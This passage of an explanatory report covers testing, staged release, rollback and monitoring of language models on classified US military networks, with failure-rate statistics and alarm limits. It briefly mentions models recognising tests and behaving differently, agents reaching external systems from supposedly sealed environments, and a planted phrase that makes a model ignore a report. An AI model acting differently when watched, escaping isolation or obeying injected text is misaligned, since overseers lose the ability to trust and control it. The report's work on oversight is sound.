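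Intelligence summaries have no such checking program. Software can verify the grade and search for a source warning, but a person has to judge whether a summary is fair. Reviewers should see the two models' answers in random order and without labels, because those who miss or dislike Claude may otherwise let that affect their marks.

### Side-by-side running

Recorded prompts gradually become less representative of the work analysts do. An operator can get more current evidence by running both models on real requests, showing analysts only the old model's answers and storing the new model's answers for comparison. Nobody depends on the new model yet, so its mistakes do no harm beyond the time it takes to review them.

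Running the old and new models side by side requires enough hardware for both. A restricted site cannot rent more GPUs for a month, but it could save a tenth of the day's requests and run them through the new model at night. The new model must be approved to process classified data before it receives any of these requests, so this comparison cannot replace the tests that come before approval.

If the old and new models handle the same request and both can send a message or change a database, that request could cause two actions. To prevent this, the operator can let the new model propose a tool call without running it, or return the stored result of the old model's call if the two calls match.

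Long conversations are harder to compare because an analyst's second question responds to the old model's first answer, which the new model did not write. The new model can continue from the old model's text, but that does not test how a whole conversation with it would go. Some analysts have to use the new model directly to test that.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a small group starts using the new model while everyone else keeps the old one. If the results are good, the operator moves more people to the new model. The first group should do work where mistakes are easy to correct, and it should include some heavy users, who are more likely to notice changes. Each person should stay with one model during a stage, because nobody could learn how the new model behaves if the software picked a model at random for every request.

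Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose the new model fails on 0.5% of requests in a way the old one did not. If 5% of a headquarters' 2,000 daily requests go to the new model, it receives 100 a day and fails this way about once every two days. It takes six days for the chance of at least one such failure to reach 95%, and users still have to recognise and report it. A two-day stage would produce no such failure more than a third of the time.

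Small sites may not have enough requests for a staged release to work. Several sites that run the same model could replace it at different times and share their results, if their security rules allow it. Staged release does not replace targeted tests. In 2025, Anthropic released changes to a small group first, and serious faults still reached its customers.

A staged release is hard to fit within a fixed deadline. Under the 180-day order, a unit that received an approved replacement in the fifth month had only a month to complete all the stages. A unit that received it in the second month could run Claude and its replacement together for four months. Approving a replacement early therefore did more for predictability than making the final switch quickly could.

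### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the previous system when the new one fails. Keeping the old weights is not enough, because engineers will have changed prompts, output readers and search indexes to suit the new model. Running the old model with the new prompts creates a combination that nobody has tested. The site should store each release as a complete set and practise restoring it before moving any users to the new model.

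Storing the old model usually costs little compared with the GPUs that run it. Keeping it loaded and ready uses more hardware but lets the operator switch back in minutes. If the model is only on disk, the site must load and check it before switching. The old system also needs a valid authorization, or the site may have a working copy that it is not permitted to use.

The operator should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, for example more than two missing source warnings in a day. Otherwise, people may argue in the middle of an operation about whether the failures are serious while more accumulate. After the rollback, summaries that the faulty model wrote will still be in the files, and other analysts may already have used them, so the operator needs the version record to find and recheck them.

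The Pentagon could not rely on ordinary rollback, because the old model was the one it had to remove. After the deadline, a unit whose replacement failed would have needed either an exemption to go back to Claude or a second approved model from another supplier. Reuters reported in March that officials and contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would allow a rapid return if the Department changed its mind. Anthropic's legal challenge was still pending in November, so a return remained possible. A contractor could keep Claude's old prompts and test results without keeping the model, which would make a return much easier. But if Anthropic supplied a newer Claude, the operator would have to run the 1,000 prompts again, because that would be another replacement.

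## Testing before deployment under US military rules

A regression test compares a new model with the one it replaces. The first model on a network has no predecessor, so testers have to judge it against requirements. The US military has detailed rules for testing weapons this way, but for language models it has mostly advice, plus a new law whose main deadlines are still in the future.

### Weapons and the software that feeds them

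The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons may still point out possible targets and rank the selected ones.

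The directive requires several kinds of testing for both:

- **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that the hardware and software meet their specification and do the job, and they repeatedly test the system against cyberattack.
- **Developmental testing.** Testers look for faults while the system is still in development.
- **Operational testing.** Testers try the system in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
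- **Testing after changes.** Once the first operational test is over, any further change needs tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

Testers also have to look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. The directive leaves the methods to other documents. For example, a Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems recommends continuous testing and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail.

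The requirement to test after changes would also apply to an OpenAI model that became part of a weapon, although OpenAI's published contract wording omits this requirement.

The armed services carry out the tests. The Under Secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, oversees developmental testing, and the Pentagon's test office oversees operational testing. Michael also receives monthly figures on how quickly AI projects deploy, so he is responsible for both their speed and part of their testing.

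Autonomous weapons outside a few mainly defensive categories also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In an urgent case the Deputy Secretary can waive this review. The tests are still required, but the officials no longer check that they took place. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by policy. Such a weapon may avoid the senior review even though its software has all the capabilities the review is meant to examine.

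Outsiders can't tell how often the review stops a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. The directive sets no numerical pass mark. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noticed that the 2023 version had replaced a requirement to "ensure" that weapons work as intended with one to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since testers can only sample a system's behaviour, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

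The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a model that summarises intelligence reports. Whether it covers targeting software is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven platform, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. If Maven counted as part of a weapon system, the directive's tests would apply to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Department would need a new definition before it could treat a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definition, a language model can probably influence a strike without undergoing the directive's tests.

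The definition may change soon. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by late November, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

### Rules for language models

The test office's rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. They mainly cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". The manual expressly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

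The military's most detailed rules for testing AI therefore do not cover Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The Department still tests such models, as it did with each version of Claude Gov, but the manual sets no common standard for those tests.

Much of the manual would still suit language models. Each service's test agency must withhold a set of test data from the developer so that nobody can tune the model to pass. The data should resemble real missions and include faulty inputs and kinds of example absent from training. Testers evaluate the model as part of the complete system and consider whether compressing it for a different device changes its behaviour. The test plan must also explain how the operator will notice changes that require new tests.

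A project's manager must give testers access to the model's training data and technical specifications. This would be difficult with a commercial language model, because developers usually keep both secret and a customer that buys a finished model may not be able to demand them.

The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance and best practices on testing AI, and has a toolkit for generative AI. The effect of such guidance depends on the people who run each project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit of similar advice, a 2021 memorandum with six principles for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow them, but four said their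 project's requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Some of the 10 projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to show how common these gaps are. A more general problem is that the Pentagon had filled only three of the 10 posts in the division that teaches project staff about the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, noted that the memorandum is "not a department instruction".

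Some binding rules cover language models, but only for particular uses. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon developers have had to review and security-test AI-written code as rigorously as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They also have to record which models and versions they used. No formal instruction requires an analyst to check a summary written by the same model.

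Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a cross-office team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write one assessment framework for the whole Department. The framework will apply to AI that the Department develops or buys and will include performance standards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Lawfare, it must also contain testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles". A separate provision, Section 6603, requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, based on the risk of each use.

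AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for creating the team and June 2027 for the framework. The Department has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and the team must disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The Department wants each new model within 30 days of its release, so it could install several generations before the framework exists.

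Public sources do not show whether the team has started work. Two months after the deadline for creating the team, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had gone from one AI supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff and infrastructure.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in November 2026 | Does it apply to a model that summarises reports? |
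|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | 2023 version; update overdue | No |
| Manual 5000.101 | AI in military systems, mainly supervised learning | 2024 version excludes generative AI | No |
| Generative AI toolkit | Generative AI | Guidance | Yes, as advice |
| Section 1533 | AI that the Department develops or buys | Law; framework due in June 2027 | Yes, once the framework exists |

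### The cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be an obvious place to develop the missing test procedures for generative AI. Congress created it in 1983, after poor testing had let defective weapons through, and made it report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems.

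GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six just after them. If the office still oversees 173 programmes, there are now just under four. The workload per post would then be most of the way back to its old level, partly because the office regained some posts and partly because it oversees fewer programmes.

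The average does not show the loss of expertise. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's finding that staff had to take on programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months, they also had no access to test data stored by the contractor. (The letter gives 126 posts before the cut, more than GAO's table shows.) The testing office also lacks secure workspace, which is a serious problem for AI on classified networks because testers cannot read the model's answers outside a secure room.

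In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might worsen the office's second opinions but might not reduce safety. The services still do the testing themselves. But Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, predicted that it would be unable to meet its legal duties, CBS News reported. GAO's later findings support Behler about capacity. GAO concluded that the risk of undocumented shortfalls had increased, but its findings do not show that a dangerous system has already gone undetected.

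The cuts affect the testing of language models indirectly. The office's manual did not cover these models before the cuts either, but writing procedures for them takes specialists, and the office now has fewer. By 31 July 2026 its unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, so outsiders have less evidence of what it still checks.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

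Suppose the testers have all the staff and access they need, and the model passes every test. The earlier calculation for 299 clean trials works for any number of tests, n. If the model fails on a share p of requests, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, p is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000, so a model that passed every test could still fail about 100 times a day on a network that handles 100,000 daily requests.

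| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound | Possible failures a day at 2,000 requests | At 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 50 days | 1 |

The real failure rate may be much lower than this upper bound, or even zero, but the bound can also be wrong. If eight suppliers each delivered a new model every month for a year, and all 96 models failed on exactly 0.1% of requests, about five of them (5%) would still pass all 3,000 tests.

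A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.16%, and the testers would need about 4,750 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. After a fix, only tests with new prompts can support the bound, because engineers chose the fix to make the model pass the old ones.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose someone writes 100 scenarios and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the model always passes or fails every version of a scenario together, the testers really have 100 tests, even though the test report would list 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or almost 3,000 failures a day at 100,000 daily requests.

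### When test prompts differ from real requests

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will get in use. Suppose all 3,000 prompts are typed reports, but a tenth of the real requests include scans of handwritten notes. The tests then give an upper limit of about 90 failures a day on the 90,000 typed requests, but no limit for the handwritten ones. If the model misreads 5% of the scans, it makes 500 more errors a day, and the total could be almost six times what the bound seemed to allow.

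Including only a few examples of each kind of request gives a loose upper bound on the failure rate for that kind. If 30 of the 3,000 tests use handwritten notes and the model passes them all, the upper bound for handwriting is 9.5%, which allows 950 failures a day. To lower the bound to 0.1% for each of ten kinds of request, the testers would need 3,000 tests of each kind, or 30,000 in total.

Before deployment, testers have no real requests to the system to sample. They can collect questions that analysts ask an older model or their colleagues, but people change their requests once they know what a new tool can do. For other kinds of AI, the manual addresses this by letting the independent test set grow over time. It also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment.

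The failure rate on random prompts doesn't predict how often a model will fail when an enemy chooses its inputs. If a phrase makes the model ignore the rest of a report, and the phrase appears in one ordinary report in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. An enemy who discovers the phrase can put it in every message he expects the US to intercept. Testers therefore need to search for weaknesses as an enemy would, however many random tests the model has passed.

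### What testers can't reproduce

University researchers, independent evaluators and most of a developer's staff are not allowed to see the classified reports that the model will summarise, so they write unclassified substitutes. These tend to be tidier than real reports and to lack their abbreviations, code names and contradictions. Even testers with clearances may not have access to every compartment. One advantage of secrecy is that classified test prompts are very unlikely to end up in a commercial developer's training data.

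Testers usually can't let an unproven model send real messages or change a live database, so they connect it to simulated tools. Suppose the simulated search tool always returns ten reports, but the real one returns nothing when the user lacks clearance for the relevant files. A model that passed every test might tell an analyst that no reports on a unit exist, when the analyst isn't allowed to see them. The manual tells testers to check above all how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its environment, and this example suggests that the check should include how the real tools fail.

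**Long tasks.** An agent that investigates a question may take 200 steps, such as searches, calculations and edits. If testers have shown only that each step fails less than 0.1% of the time, the chance that something goes wrong during the task could be as high as

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which would lower the figure, or it may build on the mistake, and one early error could then spoil the rest of the task. Testing whole tasks shows which happens. Each test takes longer, but 299 tests without a failure again put the failure rate for complete tasks below 1%.

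**Combinations of components.** Suppose a site has three models, two types of GPU, five system prompts, four versions of a filter and six tools that an administrator can switch on or off. There are then 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 2^6 = 7,680 possible systems, and running 3,000 tests on each would take about 23 million runs. Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual lists, can reduce the work. A few dozen well-chosen systems can cover every pair of settings, such as every filter with every system prompt. This finds faults that two components cause together, but it can still miss those that need three, such as Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, which depended on the model, the batch size and the neighbouring operations. A simpler defence is to approve only a handful of combinations and prevent administrators from running the others.

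Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently than they would in real use, so even a long series of clean results can make a model look better behaved than it is. AI agents have also reached external systems from environments that their operators thought were sealed, so the isolation of a restricted network needs testing too.

### Faster fielding or fuller testing

Supporters of faster fielding point to what is lost by waiting. If a model would save each of 1,000 analysts half an hour a day, they lose 15,000 hours of work for every 30 days of testing. During a war, delay may also lead to deaths. Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Officials must reuse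 evidence that another agency has accepted and grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

Reusing test results at a second site is sound when that site runs the same model with the same serving stack and gives it similar requests. A clean record in a logistics office is weak evidence about how a model will rank targets, even if the software is identical.

Another argument for speed is that real use is the best test. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan for an autonomous warfare command, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Real missions provide inputs that laboratory prompts may lack, but there are few missions, and a system that succeeds in all 20 runs of an exercise could still have a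 failure rate of 14%. Testing in combat also means that people suffer the consequences of each failure.

To move quickly, the Department set up a Barrier Removal Board in its AI strategy of January 2026. Kane and Chaudhry say the board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09, the manual and the toolkit are the Department's own rules, so the board may be able to set parts of them aside, but it cannot waive Section 1533, which is statute.

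Opponents of this approach mostly accept that some of the old process needed to be removed. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of barriers long overdue, but they object that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and then work around it. They add that NSPM-11 lists reliability and control among its aims but provides neither an office nor money to pursue them. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risk if the new version of Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

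Congress is considering proposals for both more oversight of military AI and faster deployment. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 has one section on reporting AI incidents and another on deploying AI models rapidly. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. Such a command would know its missions better than an outside tester, but it would be judging systems it had chosen and wanted to use.

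How much testing conflicts with speed depends on whether a program or a person marks the answers. If a program marks them and each test takes ten seconds, 3,000 tests take about eight hours, well within the 30-day target for new models. If a person needs ten minutes per answer, the same tests take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four reviewers. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take the same reviewers more than seven months.

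A month of testing is therefore long enough to find frequent faults and bring the bound near 0.1%, but rarely long enough to do better on work that people have to judge. That may be acceptable for summaries that an analyst checks against the original report, but it is a poor basis for ranking targets at the pace of the Iran campaign. There, 1,000 targets in 24 hours meant one every 86 seconds, which leaves a reviewer little time to catch a mistake. An interim approval could allow the model to write summaries but withhold it from target ranking until testers have finished.

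## Monitoring a model when its logs cannot leave the network

Once a model is in use, someone has to monitor its answers for faults that the tests missed. On a classified network, the developer usually can't do this.

Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Presumably the Department or its contractors can read them.

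Because the safeguard scores prompts, it can help detect misuse, such as a user asking for something the rules forbid. It would not detect a bad answer to a harmless prompt. If Claude dropped the source warning from a routine summary, the prompt would still get the same low score.

### Who can notice a fault

An analyst who has read the original report can tell when a summary is wrong, but sees only a few answers a day and may not know whether colleagues have the same problem. Administrators can see that answers have become slower or shorter on one server, but may not be allowed to read the answers. Anthropic sees neither prompts nor answers, and learns of a fault only if the Department describes it.

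Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. This may mean that Claude worked well, but Anthropic would have received the same feedback if users had noticed faults and been unable to describe them outside the network. Anthropic did learn of the CDC's refusals, but they involved a commercial model.

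Vinay claims that users notice falling quality long before monitoring systems do. The paper offers no measurements, though Anthropic's 2025 faults fit the claim. An isolated site has fewer users to notice problems, so its operators need to look for faults deliberately.

### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems people run into when they monitor deployed AI systems. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for NIST in 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The paper divides monitoring into six kinds, and the last column of the table applies each one to the intelligence summaries.

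| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of summaries that keep source warnings |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failure rate of each server |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users, and are its outputs good? | How often analysts check the original report |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Reports that contain hidden instructions to the model |
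| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Searches for information about Americans |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Civilians harmed after a mistaken summary |

Operational monitoring is the type most likely to catch a fault in how a model is served, but it was one of the two types that received the least attention in the workshops and papers. Claude Gov's risk scores are mainly for security and compliance, so a site that relied on them would have no measure of answer quality.

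One workshop participant asked how to monitor a system "in an air-gapped, secure environment". Rao and colleagues list the question among the unsolved problems. Most of the other obstacles they describe also affect connected systems:

- Correct answers to compare the model's answers with are often late, expensive or unavailable.
- Organisations lack agreed limits for how far performance may fall before someone has to act.
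- Logs are scattered across many machines.
- Developers do not know how people use their model unless the customer tells them.

Isolation makes the last obstacle much worse, because secrecy rules may forbid the customer from telling them. The findings come from workshop notes and other people's papers, so they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common each is.

### Data drift in a frozen model

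A US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 is an example of data drift. An experimental program for recognising missiles worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an angle, and was then given data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying that the program's accuracy was then about 25%, although it was 90% confident in its answers.

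This old result comes from an image recognition experiment in which the data changed suddenly rather than over months, but the same thing can happen to a frozen language model. If a headquarters adopts a report template that moves the warning about an unreliable source from the first line to a footnote, a model that has mostly seen warnings at the top may start to leave them out.

The test also shows why an operator should not rely on a model's own confidence. The program's confidence implied ten errors in 100 detections, but there were about 75. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would probably have missed the problem.

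An operator can monitor the model's inputs instead. An embedding model can compare this month's reports with the reports used to test the model. If the new reports form a separate group, somebody should check how well the model handles them. The comparison requires no correct answers, but it shows only that the reports have changed. It can also miss a change in what they mean. If an enemy reuses the code name of an old exercise for a real attack, the reports may look the same as before, and the model may describe the attack as an exercise.

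The US Navy monitors for data drift in Project AMMO, which trains underwater drones to recognise mines. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* quotes a Pentagon official, Alex Campbell, who explains that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time needed to update the drones' models from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

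The project grew in 2026 because of Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026) reports a contract worth up to $100 million for software that can train drones to identify new types of mine within days. Tom's Hardware adds that the software should let operators spot and correct failures in the field instead of sending data back to a laboratory. The published figures cover the speed of updates but not how many mines the drones find.

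### A weekly check and its alarm limit

A site can check for changes in the model or its serving stack by testing it every week. Suppose it has a bank of several thousand prompts that a program can mark. Each week the program draws 400 at random, and in acceptance testing the model passed 95%. Even if nothing changes, the weekly score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 1.09 percentage points

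A common rule is to raise an alarm when the score falls three standard deviations below the baseline:

95 − 3 × 1.09 ≈ 91.7%

With this limit, a healthy model causes a false alarm only about once in ten years. But if the true pass rate falls to 93%, the score drops below the limit in about one week in six, so the operator would wait six or seven weeks on average for an alarm. At a headquarters with 2,000 requests a day, the model would give about 1,800 extra bad answers in that time.

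Using more prompts reduces the effect of chance, so the operator can set the limit closer to the baseline:

| Prompts per week | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm each week if the pass rate falls to 93% | If it falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91.7% | 16% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 47% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,600 | 93.4% | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| 2,500 | 93.7% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

At ten seconds per prompt, 2,500 prompts take about seven hours, so a site could run them overnight. If people have to mark the answers, even 400 a week may be too many.

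A site that can't run more prompts can combine the results of several weeks. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls that would not cause an alarm on their own. The healthy model fails about 20 of the 400 prompts, and a model with a 93% pass rate fails about 28. Each week, the operator subtracts the midpoint, 24, from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 14.

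| Week | Failures | Pass rate | Difference from 24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 94.5% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 29 | 92.8% | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 93.3% | +3 | 8 |
| 4 | 31 | 92.3% | +7 | 15 (alarm) |

None of these scores is below 91.7%, so the simple limit would not have triggered an alarm. The cumulative sum detects a fall to 93% in about four weeks on average, with no more false alarms than the simple limit. The simple limit is still useful for detecting a sudden, large fall, and a site can easily use both.

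The operator could also detect small falls sooner by setting the limit at two standard deviations, or 92.8%. This would catch the fall to 93% in nearly half the weeks but cause one or two false alarms a year. If the site tested ten kinds of task this way, each with its own 400 prompts, it would have around 15 false alarms a year. Each one takes engineers away from other work and may interrupt the service. After several investigations that find nothing, staff are likely to take the next alarm less seriously.

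Drawing new prompts each week makes it harder for engineers to tune the system to the test, and covers more kinds of request over a year. But some weeks will have harder prompts than others. If the server gives repeatable answers, the operator can also rerun a small fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with reference outputs. Even one changed word can then indicate that the system has changed.

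The prompt bank also goes out of date. A frozen model could pass 95% of last year's prompts indefinitely while failing on this month's reports. The site therefore needs to add recent material and score it separately, which also helps distinguish data drift from a change in the system.

### Reviewing real answers

The best way to find out how the model handles current work is to have people compare a random sample of its real answers with the original reports. They can notice misleading emphasis or a missing warning that a marking program would overlook, even if no one expected that kind of error.

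A small sample will miss rare faults, however. If the model drops the source warning in 2% of summaries, a reviewer who reads 50 a week has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case in a given week. If the fault occurs in one summary in 1,000, the chance is 5%. The reviewer also needs clearance for every report in the sample. If the most restricted reports are left out, nobody checks how the model handles them.

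People may also approve answers without really checking them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about Project Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A log of that session would show a person approving every result, which looks the same as a log of careful review.

A site can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by secretly mixing in summaries with known errors. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and find real errors in 3% of the model's summaries. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the true error rate is about 5%. Someone has to remove the planted summaries afterwards so that no analyst relies on them.

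A second language model could mark many more answers than people can. But if it runs on the same servers, a serving fault may affect both models, and the marking model may then approve the damaged answers.

Usage figures are another signal that is easy to collect. Kraus recounts that when Project Maven first deployed its software in Somalia, special operators found it useless and disconnected it. A sudden fall in requests from one unit gives the system's operator a reason to ask what went wrong. Usage figures will not reveal a fault that users haven't noticed, such as a warning missing from a fluent summary.

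### Logs that record the version

When a check or a reviewer finds a problem with an answer, the operator needs to know which system produced it. Each log entry should contain the time, the server, and the versions of the weights, inference software, system prompt, filter and search index. Recording the seed and batch size as well makes the answer easier to reproduce.

Suppose reviewers find errors in 5% of answers, up from 3%. The log shows that the error rate stayed at 3% on server A but rose to 7% on server B on the day an administrator updated that server's graphics driver. The log gives the operator a likely cause and a list of answers to recheck, which the overall error rate would not.

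Logs cannot show that an answer is wrong, and they only help with changes that somebody recorded. If the log did not record the driver, server B's errors would have no obvious cause. Gathering logs can also be slow if each device in the field stores its own until someone collects it.

A full log contains the prompts and answers, so it is as secret as the intelligence reports. The site can store the version details separately and let more engineers see them. Without reading any intelligence, those engineers could then find that errors rose after an update.

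### Reporting a fault across the boundary

If the fault is in the weights or the developer's software, the site has to describe it to the developer. Somebody must check that the description contains no secrets before it leaves the network. A sanitised fault report keeps enough detail to reproduce the fault and leaves out everything classified.

Take the summaries that lose a warning in a footnote. The site could prepare a report like this:

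1. An engineer reruns the original prompt and confirms that the warning disappears.
2. The engineer removes pages from the report until only a few sentences and the footnote remain, checking each time that the fault still occurs.
3. An analyst replaces the real places, units and dates with invented ones.
4. The engineer runs the new prompt ten times. The warning disappears in eight of the answers.
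5. A reviewer with the authority to release information checks the text and approves it.
6. The site sends the developer the prompt, the answers, the failure count and the software versions.

The developer can now look for the fault on its own machines. This should work well for faults in formatting, refusals on broad subjects and instructions the model regularly ignores. It works badly when the fault depends on the secret itself. If the model refuses only when a particular person's name appears, replacing that name with an invented one will make the fault disappear. A fault that occurs only with certain batch sizes may also fail to appear on the developer's machines.

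Even a report with no secret text can reveal sensitive information. Ten reports in a week about summaries of submarine movements would suggest what the analysts were working on. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that the times and details of activity in incident reports could help outsiders identify users.

The site and the developer can avoid much of this by sharing a set of unclassified test prompts in advance. The site then only has to report, for example, that prompts 112 and 305 failed after a certain update, and the developer can look them up. For faults that these prompts don't reveal, the site could at least send a figure, such as a rise in refusals from 0.4% to 2%. The developer would then know that something was wrong but have little to help it find the cause.

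### Vendor staff with clearances

A security-cleared engineer from the developer can examine the original prompt on the network, so nobody has to sanitise it first. The engineer may also recognise signs that the site's staff would miss, such as unusual logits or a badly formatted prompt. This is probably the best way to diagnose a fault that depends on classified text or on the site's hardware.

Arranging cleared access for a developer's staff takes time. According to the California court, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed the company to support classified projects, but individual employees also need their own clearances and a reason to see the material. A developer that applied for clearance only after a fault appeared could easily be too late to help.

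Cleared engineers can't freely discuss what they see with colleagues outside, who may include the only person who understands the faulty component. They may also not know enough to notice that a fluent summary misrepresents an enemy's plans. And they work for the company whose product is at fault, so the customer should judge for itself how serious the problem is.

### When to stop using the model

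Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what would happen after monitoring found an anomaly. An operator can decide in advance which results call for an investigation, which for suspending one kind of task and which for taking the model out of service.

If the true pass rate has fallen to 93%, repeating a failed weekly check with 400 prompts has an 84% chance of giving a score above the limit. An operator who waits for that repeat before suspending anything would therefore dismiss most real alarms of this size. A repeat with 2,500 prompts and a limit of 93.7% would confirm the fall about nine times out of ten.

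The criteria for suspending a model should also depend on the harm an error could do. Extra spaces in a summary may never justify a suspension, but a single invented target could. For summaries, the operator should compare the model with whatever would replace it. If analysts working by hand omit 3% of source warnings, suspending a model that omits 2% would increase the number of missing warnings. If an older version is approved, the operator can roll back to it to keep the service running during the investigation.

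Somebody on every shift needs the authority to suspend the model. If only a senior official can do so, a fault found at midnight may affect a whole night's reports. The person on duty will sometimes suspend a model that is working properly, and analysts will lose the use of it for a few hours. That is probably acceptable for target ranking, but for routine summaries the operator might let the model continue until morning with a warning on every answer.
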